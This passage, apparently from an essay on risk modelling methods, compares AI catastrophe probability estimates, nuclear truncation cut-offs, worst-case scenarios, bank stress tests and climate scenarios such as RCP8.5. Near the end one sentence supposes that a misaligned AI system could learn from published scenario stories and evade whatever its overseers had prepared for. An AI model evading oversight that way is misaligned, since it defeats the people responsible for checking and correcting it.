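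A Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how each event's probability depends on its causes, can represent such connections. However, an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to guess most of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they struggle to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Static models in general may overstate harm if defenders adapt, or understate it if attackers adapt faster.

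Jackson and colleagues favour using several imperfect models instead of searching for one correct model. Two models might disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree that one safety measure would prevent more of it than another. This agreement would be reassuring if different people had built the models from different evidence, but models that share experts or a list of scenarios could all be wrong in the same way.

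### Whether policy can use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any probability of human extinction from AI, because no past record can support one. The estimates above give their argument plenty of support. Carlsmith and Soares started from the same six premises but arrived at 5 and 69 per cent, and the tournament's specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after months of paid debate.

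Carlsmith asked readers to hold his figures "very lightly" but thought them better than a phrase such as "significant risk", which can hide a disagreement completely. The table of his and Soares's figures shows that the two differ most on the third and fifth premises. The figures are useful for locating the dispute even if they are not accurate enough to base a law on.

Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can validate an AI risk model without testing it against real outcomes. But they argue that people build such models to avoid those outcomes, so waiting for them would defeat the purpose. They think the models should help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty. This is fair, but it leaves open whether a particular estimate helps with a particular decision.

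Disagreement between estimates matters for some policies and not for others. If a safety rule were worth adopting whenever the chance of catastrophe was above 1 per cent, Carlsmith and Soares would both support it despite their disagreement. If a much more expensive measure were worth taking only above 20 per cent, the decision would depend entirely on whose estimate the government believed, and neither man could prove his. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest when a policy depends on the exact overall probability. It is weaker against estimates of the separate steps in a cyberattack, some of which researchers can measure.

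### Measurements in place of guesses

Researchers can measure such a step with an uplift study, in which they give some people access to an AI system and others none, then compare how well the two groups do at a task. Developers and outside evaluators already run these studies, for example with inexperienced hackers. Jackson and colleagues recommend using them to check parts of a risk model, even though no experiment can test a whole catastrophe.

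A trial result can raise or lower a risk estimate. Suppose a model uses a 30 per cent chance that a beginner with AI completes one step of an attack, up from 10 per cent without AI. If beginners with AI complete that step only 12 per cent of the time in a trial, the estimated frequency of the whole attack should fall by 60 per cent. If they complete it 45 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise by half.

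Small trials can easily mislead, though. If 5 of 50 people succeed without AI and 6 of 50 succeed with it, the usual statistical standard allows for anything from AI cutting the success rate by about 60 per cent to more than tripling it, even though the two results look similar. A trial also tests one system at one time. Jackson and colleagues therefore want modellers to record the assumption behind each figure and revise it when something relevant happens, such as the release of a much more capable system, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

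Real incidents can provide evidence that trials can't, because the attackers choose their own methods and the targets aren't expecting them. Murray and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic on what the company calls the "first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign". After such an attack, analysts no longer have to ask whether anyone would attempt one and can start to ask how often such attacks happen and how much damage they do.

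The answers will be incomplete for some time. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, that organisations have reasons to report selectively, and that damage estimates vary widely between sources. As attackers use AI more routinely, attacks made without it will also become harder to find for comparison, which will make it harder to tell how much of the damage AI has added.

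## Limiting scenarios by probability cut-offs and reference cases

People who model AI-assisted attacks pick a few scenarios to stand for many, but they have no objective rule for when they have enough. Regulators of older hazards have rules for keeping a list manageable. They may tell analysts to drop every scenario below a stated probability (a form of screening) or to choose one severe case (a reference scenario) to represent a whole class of events.

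### One chance in 100 million

The best-known probability cut-off applies to the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. The US Department of Energy has to calculate how the site would perform long after it closes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), its calculations "shall not include consideration of" features, events or processes with less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring per year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that features, events and processes include conditions in the rock, the decay of the engineered barriers and interactions between the two.

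The department must exclude events below that line. It may also exclude an event above the line if including it would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. The two standards on human intrusion (for example, people accidentally drilling into the waste) and groundwater have a second, much higher cut-off.

| Estimated chance per year | Standard for protecting individuals | Standards for human intrusion and groundwater |
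|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 million | Must leave out | Must leave out |
| From 1 in 100 million up to 1 in 100,000 | Include, unless the results would barely change | Must leave out |
| 1 in 100,000 or more | Include, unless the results would barely change | Include, unless the results would barely change |

The middle row shows that the cut-off is partly a policy choice, because the same event can count under one standard but not another.

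An earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations set the main limit at one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years of disposal, which is equivalent over that period to one in 100 million a year. FindLaw (2025) shows the same annual figure still in force in January 2025. The department must now also project the repository's performance over the "period of geologic stability", which lasts up to a million years. Over a million years, an event at that annual limit has about a 1 per cent chance of happening.

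A cut-off this low also obliges analysts to study everything above it. Wong, Quittmeyer and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Seismic Hazards and Developing Design Ground Motions for Yucca Mountain* that they extended the site's ground-motion curves to such rare earthquakes for this reason. For an AI scenario with a claimed probability that low, a flaw in the argument would almost certainly be more likely than the event.

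### Truncation in reactor models

Reactor analysts use cut-offs for a more practical reason. Their software converts a fault tree into "cut sets". A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident. Weglian (2026) explains in *Cut Set Analysis* that a complicated tree has too many cut sets to generate, so the software discards those below a chosen probability, which is called truncation.

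Weglian's teaching example has only five cut sets. Component A can cause the accident alone, B and E can cause it together, and so can three combinations of three components. His results are consistent with a 1 per cent chance of failure for every component. The table totals the cut sets that would remain each time an analyst lowered the cut-off tenfold.

| Lowest probability kept | Cut sets kept | Estimated chance of the accident | Estimate if A could never fail |
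|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 1 | 1.0000% | 0% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 1 | 1.0000% | 0% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.0100% | 0.0100% |
| 5 in 1 million | 2 | 1.0100% | 0.0100% |
| 5 in 10 million | 5 | 1.0103% | 0.0103% |

Analysts usually test whether truncation has removed too much by lowering the cut-off in this way. The American standard for probabilistic risk assessment, from the engineering societies ASME and ANS, gives an example of sufficient convergence in which each tenfold reduction in the cut-off changes the total by less than the one before, and the last changes it by less than 5 per cent.

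Even the first row would pass on the 5 per cent figure alone, because the four missing cut sets add only about 1 per cent to the total. That is good enough for someone who wants only the total. But engineers might also use the model to decide what to do after replacing A with a part that never fails. The most heavily truncated model would then give an accident probability of zero, while the full list gives about one in 10,000.

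Weglian describes a related problem that arises when analysts ask how much the risk would rise if a component were certain to fail. A previously negligible cut set may then matter, so they may have to rerun the whole model. In *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Čepin proposes stricter limits that account for such questions. In his examples, these limits reduced the errors in measures of each component's importance by more than a factor of ten.

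A total that has stopped changing may still be wrong. The usual formula for combining cut sets can count some accidents more than once, which caused the "frequency inflation" in the NRC's site study. Weglian notes that as analysts include more cut sets, the estimate will at some point exceed the true value, and that they can't tell when. The test also misses any cause, such as fire, that nobody put in the model.

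### Small pieces that add up

Truncation is fairly safe when analysts check the total, but a cut-off applied to each scenario alone does not limit how much probability is dropped overall. Suppose the cut-off is one in 100 million a year, and analysts drop 10,000 mutually exclusive sequences that each fall just below it. The probability that one of them occurs is almost one in 10,000 a year, which is close to the NRC's estimate for all core damage at one reactor in its recent site study.

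Splitting a serious scenario can also push it below the cut-off, as it did with Buffon's threshold. At the invented chemical store, the toxic cloud had a probability of one in 10,000 a year and accounted for 0.100 of the expected loss of 0.185 deaths. Suppose the store's rules exclude any scenario with a yearly probability below one in a million. If the analysts divide the cloud by 16 wind directions and 24 hours of the day, they get 384 scenarios with an average probability of about one in 3.8 million. If the probability is spread fairly evenly, the rules exclude all 384 and the expected loss falls to 0.085, although the store is just as dangerous as before.

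Whether an event falls below a probability cut-off depends on how broadly the rule defines the event. The probability of an earthquake is far above one in 100 million a year almost anywhere, but the probability of an earthquake of one exact size at one exact spot may be far below that. A company that wanted a reassuring result could deliberately define scenarios so narrowly that each one falls below the cut-off. Careful analysts could do the same by accident, because detail is normally a sign of good work.

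#### Group before screening

The obvious fix is to combine similar scenarios and apply the cut-off to the group. At the store, the analysts would estimate the probability that gas reaches the town by any route, at any hour and in any wind. That probability is one in 10,000, which is above the cut-off, so the gas cloud stays in the analysis.

The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a voluntary guide for reactor designers, sets out a sensible order for identifying and screening events. A team of at least three people starts with "a blank sheet of paper" and searches for initiating events, the faults or outside shocks that can start an accident. The team avoids earlier lists at first because people who start from a list tend to ask which entries apply, not what is missing. It then groups events that would make similar demands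 on the plant's safety systems. Designers may screen out an initiating event only if they give a technical reason that allows for uncertainty about the design and its operation. After working out the accident sequences, they assign every one to a category and eliminate none. Finally, they compare the result with lists for similar plants and justify any differences.

Grouping scenarios lets the list grow freely during the search while keeping the number of cases for detailed analysis small. But groups can be too broad. A group called "all accidents" would pass any probability cut-off, and nobody could learn much from it.

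The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would make more use of numerical thresholds. It follows a May 2025 executive order by President Trump, which told the agency to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The accompanying draft guidance would sort events by how often the initiating event occurs, partly because calculating the frequency of whole sequences typically requires a full risk assessment.

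Sorting by initiating event stops an analyst from pushing an accident below the threshold by adding branches to the event tree, an advantage the NRC does not mention. But an analyst can also split initiating events. If a pipe has 50 welds, "the pipe breaks" can become 50 events, each with about a fiftieth of the frequency. How often an accident starts is also a poor guide to how much harm it would do.

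The proposal would also define a middle category, the "beyond design basis event", which designers could analyse with less conservative assumptions than they use for more frequent events. That seems better than a choice between full analysis and none. However, the NRC acknowledges that its definition could remove some "non-credible" events from consideration. The proposal would keep the events that existing regulations name, including the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. The agency wrote those regulations after operating experience and risk studies had drawn attention to events outside the original design assumptions, which is a reason to be careful about removing others.

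#### Report what was dropped

Analysts should also publish the combined probability of everything they screened out. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for years. Jung, Yang and Ha (2005) present ways to estimate the probability of discarded cut sets in *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis*, and have built them into fault tree software. Choi and Cho also offer a method in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, because risk measures are otherwise calculated from an incomplete list of cut sets.

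Analysts need to report the total probability of the dropped scenarios together with the harm they could cause. Suppose the store's analysts drop 300 scenarios with an average probability of 2 in 10 million a year. The combined probability is 6 in 100,000. If none of the scenarios could kill more than 1,000 people, they add at most 0.06 deaths a year to the expected loss, about a third of the original 0.185. If some could kill 20,000 and the analysts don't know which, the upper limit is 1.2 deaths a year, and they should look at the dropped scenarios again. An upper limit like this would have answered part of the criticism of SOARCA, whose analysts left out most accidents below a frequency limit.

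Analysts should report the total probability of the dropped scenarios separately from the residual category, which covers scenarios that nobody has listed. They have identified the dropped scenarios and estimated how likely they are, so combining the two would make the unlisted scenarios look better understood than they are.

Some scenarios are excluded for reasons other than probability. The NRC's site study leaves out terrorism and sabotage, as Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) state in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*. This is reasonable for a study of accidents, but readers need to know about it if they compare the study's total with the risk of another technology. The same exclusion in an AI study would remove many of the scenarios that worry people most. A study should name the scenarios it excludes and mark their risk as not estimated, so that readers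 don't assume it is zero.

### One case to stand for many

After grouping scenarios, the analyst must still choose a case to represent each group. In the late 1940s the physicist Edward Teller chaired the committee that reviewed American reactor plans, and the NRC's guide quotes his account of its method. The committee asked each planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. Its members then tried to imagine a worse accident, and if they found a plausible one, they judged the analysis inadequate.

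This probably improved some designs, but it also made scenario inflation likely. Each round could make the worst case more severe, and the only limit was the committee's sense of what was plausible.

The modern version is the "bounding" scenario, a case at least as demanding as any other in its group. Designers may create one by combining several initiating events or exaggerating their consequences. This works for choosing equipment, by the same logic as load-testing a bridge. But the bounding case may be an accident nobody expects to happen in that form, so its consequences should not be read as a forecast.

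#### The reasonable worst case

The British government plans for emergencies with a milder kind of reference scenario. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible form of the event after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. This gives hospitals, councils and emergency services something definite to prepare for, such as a number of patients or the length of a power cut. Officials use judgment to decide which variations are too unlikely to include, because there is no fixed probability cut-off.

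Covid-19 showed the weakness of relying on one such case. The 2017 edition of the register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for other emerging infectious diseases. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and as many as 750,000 people died. In the other, several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease but spread like pandemic influenza, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

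Officials had some reason to choose the small figure, because SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, had caused few or no deaths in Britain. But they treated past outbreaks as an upper limit for future ones, much as people who live on a flood plain treat the worst recent flood.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the reliance on a single scenario, influenza, and found that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. The influenza scenario was severe enough, with far more deaths than Covid-19 eventually caused, but it assumed widespread infection, so planners had hardly considered measures to prevent it.

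The inquiry recommended moving away from single reasonable worst cases towards a wider range of scenarios. It also recommended that assessments cover prevention, long-term risks, the effects on vulnerable people and how several emergencies might combine. In its January 2025 response, the government broadly accepted the case for considering more scenarios, but the edition of the register it published that month still gives a reasonable worst case for each risk.

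Keeping the format is defensible, because local planners cannot prepare separately for dozens of pandemics. The Covid-19 case supports using a few scenarios that differ in kind. Planning for five influenza pandemics with different death tolls would have left the same gap as planning for one, but a single scenario about a new virus that spreads before people feel ill might have prompted plans for testing and isolation.

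AI does not fit the format well. The register's 2023 edition treated it as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency, and in July 2025 the government put such risks into a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. This avoids inventing a death toll for an AI disaster, but it leaves emergency planners without an AI case of the register's usual kind to test their plans against.

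### Searching for the worst plausible loss

Banks face a similar problem when they test whether they could survive a recession. If someone picks the scenario by hand, it may be too mild, or so extreme that managers ignore it. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka, Rheinberger and Summer, 2009) proposes a method that first sets how plausible a scenario must be. A computer then searches all the combinations of economic changes that meet this requirement for the one with the largest loss.

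The method measures plausibility by distance from normal conditions. Let x be a list of changes in economic factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates, measured from their expected values. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor usually varies and how closely the factors move together. The distance, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, is

d(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

With a single factor, this is just the number of standard deviations from the expected value. With several, a combination counts as further away if the factors rarely move that way together. The analyst sets a maximum distance k. If the loss is linear, meaning a weighted sum wᵀx of the changes, the worst loss within that distance is

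k × √(wᵀΣw).

The square root is the standard deviation of the loss itself, so the worst permitted loss is k standard deviations above the expected one.

If two factors each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, then wᵀΣw is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5, or 3. With k = 3, the worst loss is 3 × √3, or about 5.2, and it happens when both factors rise by about 2.6. The table compares this with scenarios someone might choose by hand.

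| First factor | Second factor | Distance | Loss | Within k = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.2 | Yes, and the worst |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.0 | No |

The scenario in the first row is less plausible than the one in the second, and it does less damage. It looks like the most cautious choice because it changes only one factor, but the two factors usually change together. Any search that pushes one factor to its limit and holds the rest fixed has this drawback, including the first stage of the AI hazard search by Wisakanto and colleagues.

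Setting the limit k in advance removes the incentive to add more frightening scenarios, because no scenario within the limit can produce a loss above 5.2, however many are added. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a larger loss is about one in 740 over the period of the test. Larger losses are still possible, and the choice of k is still a judgment, but everyone can see what limit was chosen.

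Analysts have to keep the distance fixed when they add factors. They might instead choose the region that contains 99 per cent of outcomes. With two factors that follow a bell curve, this region extends to a distance of 3.03, and the worst loss is about 5.3. If they add eight factors that have no effect on the loss, the region has to extend to 4.82, and the worst loss rises to about 8.3. This scenario inflation comes entirely from the formula, because the bank has no new way of losing money.

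All of this requires Σ. Banks can estimate it from decades of prices, interest rates and defaults, though even they find that correlations change in a crisis. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate Σ or to learn how test scores, the number of users and the quality of safeguards would combine to produce the harm.

The method also needs a normal state to measure from, but AI systems improve so quickly that next year's model may lie far outside the range of past models without surprising anyone. The harm is also unlikely to be a weighted sum, because a system that can complete nine of an attack's ten steps may cause no damage until it can complete the remaining one.

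Analysts could guess the missing numbers. In the example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 increases the worst loss only from 4.2 to 5.8, but if both standard deviations are ten times too small, the worst loss will be ten times too small as well. A bank can discover an error of that size from its own records. Insurers may eventually have enough claims to discover such an error for losses from AI-assisted fraud, but those claims would not show how far from normal a permanent loss of human control would be.

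## Deciding whether another scenario is worth adding

Cut-offs and reference cases keep a list of scenarios manageable, but the same rule applies whatever the list is for. Assessors who know which decision their estimate will inform can use a more direct test. A scenario is worth adding if it could change that decision and the better choice would save more than the extra analysis costs.

### The break-even probability

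Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes, which cost the same. Ordinary accidents have an expected loss of 100 deaths. Option 1 averts 60 per cent of that loss but none of E, the expected loss from an extreme scenario. Option 2 averts 30 per cent of the ordinary loss and half of E. Option 1 therefore averts 60 expected deaths and Option 2 averts 30 + E/2, so the two are equal when E is 60.

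If the extreme scenario would kill 8 billion people, E reaches 60 when the scenario's probability is 7.5 in a billion (60 / 8 billion).

| Probability of the extreme scenario | E | Deaths averted by Option 1 | Deaths averted by Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 60 | 34 |
| 7.5 in a billion | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 60 | 430 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 60 | 4,030 |

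No analysis can show whether an unprecedented event has a probability of 5 or 10 in a billion. Adding "everyone dies" to the list therefore hardly helps the government choose, even though that scenario could easily outweigh all the others in the expected loss.

The claim that Option 2 averts half of E is just as doubtful, because nobody can know how much of a loss a programme would prevent without knowing how the loss would happen. If Option 2 averted only 5 per cent of it, E would have to reach 600 before the choice changed, and the break-even probability would be 75 in a billion. In general, the choice changes at

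E = 30 / (b − a),

where a and b are the shares of the extreme loss that Options 1 and 2 avert. If the two shares are equal, the extreme scenario can't affect the choice, however many people it would kill.

An extreme scenario is more useful when it includes a mechanism, because evidence about the mechanism may move the probability well away from the break-even point. An assessor with good reason to estimate 1 per cent would choose Option 2 without knowing whether the true figure was 0.1 or 5 per cent.

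Knowing the mechanism may also help identify a remedy. Suppose the extreme loss depends on a single power supply, and a cheap backup would avert half of it. The government could add the backup to Option 1, which would then avert 60 + E/2 deaths. That is 30 more than Option 2 at any value of E, so people who disagree completely about the probability could still agree on what to do.

Less extreme scenarios often have break-even probabilities that can be checked against evidence. If the scenario would kill 10,000 people, the choice changes at a probability of 0.6 per cent, and accident records or experiments might show whether the true probability is higher or lower. Whether to look for that evidence depends on its cost. Suppose the government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that E is 10 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 200. The average is 29, so it would choose Option 1. A study that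 revealed the true value would change the choice only if E were 200, in which case Option 2 would avert 130 deaths and Option 1 would avert 60. The study therefore has a 10 per cent chance of averting 70 more deaths, so it is worth at most seven averted deaths. If the same money could avert ten deaths elsewhere, the government should skip the study.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

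This test works only for scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find and price new AI scenarios continually. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". The method is meant to move events from the third group to the second before they happen, and so counter the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the past can occur.

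An agency would write a detailed story of one catastrophe and send it to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who would estimate its probability and losses. The underwriters would also keep revising their estimates for events that had happened. The agency would combine all the estimates into a total, publish the story and the figures, and start again with a new story.

The idea comes from an exercise that the US government runs under its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Insurers receive a precise description of an attack that has never happened and estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The exercise shows that companies can estimate the losses from an imagined event. But as Carpenter and colleagues note, it mainly collects loss estimates, so it provides little evidence that underwriters can estimate the probability of something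 unprecedented. For the most extreme AI scenarios, the probability is usually harder to estimate than the losses.

Carpenter and colleagues also give a formula for what an analyst misses by not speculating. For each imagined risk k, let λ be the expected number of events a year, ξ the average loss from one event, and π the share of the risk that the analyst would have noticed anyway. The error in the analyst's estimate is

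Σ (πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ.

It is negative because π is below one. Here is an invented example with two risks:

| Imagined risk | Events per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Share noticed anyway (π) | Yearly loss missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | 0.01 | $10 billion | 70% | $30 million |
| Collapse of a power grid | 0.001 | $500 billion | 20% | $400 million |

The underwriters' estimates add up to $600 million a year, and the analyst who does not speculate leaves out $430 million of that. But the formula measures only how far the analyst is from the underwriters, who may be wrong. If the grid would really collapse only once in 100,000 years, the true total is $105 million, which is much closer to the analyst's $170 million than to the underwriters' $600 million.

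Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. They claim that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios. That is plausible if the aim is to find hazards, but the example shows that it can be wrong if the aim is an accurate total.

### Can the underwriters correct the stories?

The model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average zero, so they make the total less certain without pushing it up or down. This is reasonable for independent errors. If 25 underwriters each make independent errors with a standard deviation equal to the true loss, the error in their average has a standard deviation one-fifth as large. But if all 25 rely on the same loss model and it overestimates the loss by a factor of three, their average will be three times the true loss, and adding more underwriters who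 use that model won't reduce the error.

Averaging several small probabilities also gives the highest one the most weight, as it did at Yucca Mountain. If one underwriter's figure is ten times too high and another's is ten times too low, their average is about five times too high.

Carpenter and colleagues discuss inflated estimates as "hyperanxiety". They consider a "red line" event, whose expected loss is large enough to make a regulator delay or prohibit an AI system. If both the writers and the underwriters are too anxious, they may wrongly judge that an event crosses that line, and someone who had never taken part in the exercise might judge better.

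They find that this is more likely in early rounds, because the model averages the estimates from successive stories about the same risk. Suppose the red line is $100 million a year and earlier estimates average $40 million. A new estimate of $400 million raises the average to $220 million if it comes in the second round, but only to $76 million if it comes in the tenth. Averaging protects against a single panicked estimate, but it would also dilute a single correct warning.

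The model adds the estimates for different risks instead of averaging them, so it could count a cyberattack twice if the writers describe it as two separate risks.

In the more hopeful case, the writers are anxious but the underwriters are calm and give the story a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that separating the two jobs makes this scepticism possible. It probably helps, because people who have spent weeks building a story may find it hard to call it very improbable. But their result assumes that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. The opposite seems at least as likely, because the largest disasters have the fewest precedents.

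Separating the jobs does not guarantee independent judgments either. The underwriters have to read the story, and its details may make the disaster seem more likely. Publishing each round's figures gives the next round's underwriters a number to copy. Insurers that sell cover against AI losses might also benefit if their customers believed the risk was high. An agency could test for some of these effects by giving one group the full story and another a two-line summary, or by including a few invented stories about events whose frequency is known.

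### When to stop

Carpenter and colleagues recommend another round of writing and pricing a story whenever the benefits at least equal the cost. The benefits are a more accurate estimate, any safety measures the story suggests, and the value of keeping options open. They expect the early rounds to bring the greatest gains if people outside the exercise would gradually have noticed the same risks anyway. Lessons from one attack may also apply to similar ones, which reduces the value of further stories. But they accept that continuing "infinitely" might be the best policy as long as there are new kinds of catastrophe left to imagine.

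Another reason the rule may continue the search too long is that it measures the gain in accuracy by how much the estimate changes. A scenario with a huge estimated loss therefore appears worth adding even if no decision depends on it, especially if that loss is inflated. The break-even test is stricter because it counts only changes that could lead to a better choice. The Good–Turing estimate can show whether a search is still producing new scenarios, but not whether any of them matter to the decision.

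A story is most likely to pass the stricter test if it includes a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. Carpenter and colleagues include such turning points in their definition of a useful story because they show where a safety measure could work. But if the stories are published, criminals could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system might avoid whatever its overseers were prepared for. Keeping some stories secret would reduce these risks but also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

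### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Many people have long used an extreme climate scenario, RCP8.5, without a stated probability. Researchers published it in 2011 as the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. In this scenario, there is no climate policy, coal use increases fivefold, and carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by the end of the century.

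Hausfather, Peters and Forster say in *On the death of RCP8.5* that RCP8.5 represented about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy that were then available. This doesn't mean it had a 10 per cent chance, because the percentile depends on which scenarios modellers had chosen to write and applies only to a world without climate policy. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, quote Detlef van Vuuren, a leading scenario developer, as saying RCP8.5 was always meant to be a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

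Many scientists nevertheless treated it as the expected future. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a coral reef paper, for example, calls it "business-as-usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. This is scenario inflation, because relabelling the scenario raised the expected warming without new evidence.

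Critics had raised the problem years before the scenario was replaced. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate scientist Michael Mann objected, complaining that a newspaper opinion piece had used a similar argument by Hausfather to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. His concern about how people would use the criticism was fair, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely.

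*'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) reports that Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy argued that RCP8.5 was the most appropriate pathway for assessing impacts up to 2050. Even if they were right, this would not justify using it as the forecast for 2100, since much of its coal expansion comes after 2050. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions have since been closer to RCP4.5, a much lower pathway.

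Other defenders point out that very high emissions scenarios can reveal dangers that appear only at high levels of warming. Warming may also release more carbon from natural sources than expected, so the climate could become very hot even if human emissions stay below those in RCP8.5. These are good reasons to study a hot world, but they don't make RCP8.5 a good forecast of emissions.

The scenario is not in the new set that will inform the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, conclude that the emissions in its successor, SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared the old and new scenarios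 using the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | What it represents | Median warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | Highest scenario in the 2013 assessment | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Highest scenario in the 2021 assessment | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | Highest new scenario, with climate policies rolled back | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium | Current policies continue | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |

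The new High scenario has about half the total carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 between 2024 and 2100. SSP5-8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of that difference to real progress and the rest to a starting point that was never particularly likely. The split is uncertain because nobody knows what emissions would have been without that progress.

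Extreme warming remains possible even if the emissions scenario is removed. The High scenario's range reaches 4.4°C, and warming continues after 2100. Planners therefore still need to consider very high temperatures, but they should ask how likely those temperatures are from any cause, not only from a fivefold increase in coal use.

The new set could produce the same confusion as the old one. Van Vuuren and colleagues describe plausibility as a subjective judgment and give no probabilities, because the available methods require assumptions that many other researchers do not share. They define the High scenario as emissions "as high as plausible" and expect it to be less likely than the middle scenarios. Anyone who needs an expected value will still have to find probabilities elsewhere. For example, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*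 uses one set of probabilistic projections to estimate that the chance of emissions above SSP5-8.5 in 2100 is well below 1 per cent.

Even a rough probability like this can settle some decisions. Suppose a town could pay an extra $100 million for a higher sea wall, which would prevent $50 million of damage if warming is moderate and $400 million if it is extreme. The higher wall is worth the money only if the chance of extreme warming is above one in seven, or about 14 per cent. Planners don't need to know whether that chance is 1 or 5 per cent, since the higher wall isn't worth the money at either figure. But they would build it if they treated extreme warming as the expected future.

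*Overstating the Financial Risks of Climate Change*, a strongly critical essay by Weinkle, describes a much weaker standard. Weinkle reports that the White House science office defended the use of extreme emissions scenarios by saying that the resulting climates "cannot be ruled out". Almost any scenario could meet that standard, including one with a probability of one in a billion. She also notes that all 19 climate analysis firms in a 2021 United Nations survey used an extreme scenario. This can be reasonable if a firm is only testing what a building could withstand, but it becomes a mistake if customers read the result as the expected loss.

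### Searching for the conditions of failure

The sea wall example has only two futures, but a computer model can produce thousands. Scenario discovery reduces them to a few groups that matter to a decision. Analysts choose a policy, run the model many times with different assumptions, and mark the runs in which the policy fails. A search program then looks for a simple set of conditions that most of the failures share.

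At the invented chemical store, analysts might test an evacuation plan in 1,000 simulated leaks, varying the size of the leak, the wind and the warning time. They count the plan as a failure if more than ten people die, which happens in 150 runs. The program picks out two conditions, a leak of more than 20 tonnes and less than ten minutes' warning. Both conditions hold in 160 runs, and the plan fails in 120 of those. The runs that meet both conditions include 80 per cent of all failures (120 / 150), and the plan fails in 75 per cent of those runs (120 / 160).

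The analysts can now discuss one scenario, a large leak with little warning, instead of 150. This also suggests a remedy, a faster alarm, which would remove one of the conditions. Running the model another 10,000 times would produce many more failures, but probably no new scenarios for managers to consider. In a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the corresponding conditions might be a high success rate for beginners and slow repair of software flaws, both of which researchers can measure.

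However, the share of runs that fail is not a probability. If the analysts had simulated more large leaks, the plan would have failed in a larger share of runs, even though the store was no more dangerous. They still have to estimate how often large leaks with short warnings happen. Scenario discovery also can't find a failure whose cause is missing from the model, so it does not solve the completeness problem.

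### Checking whether the ranking survives

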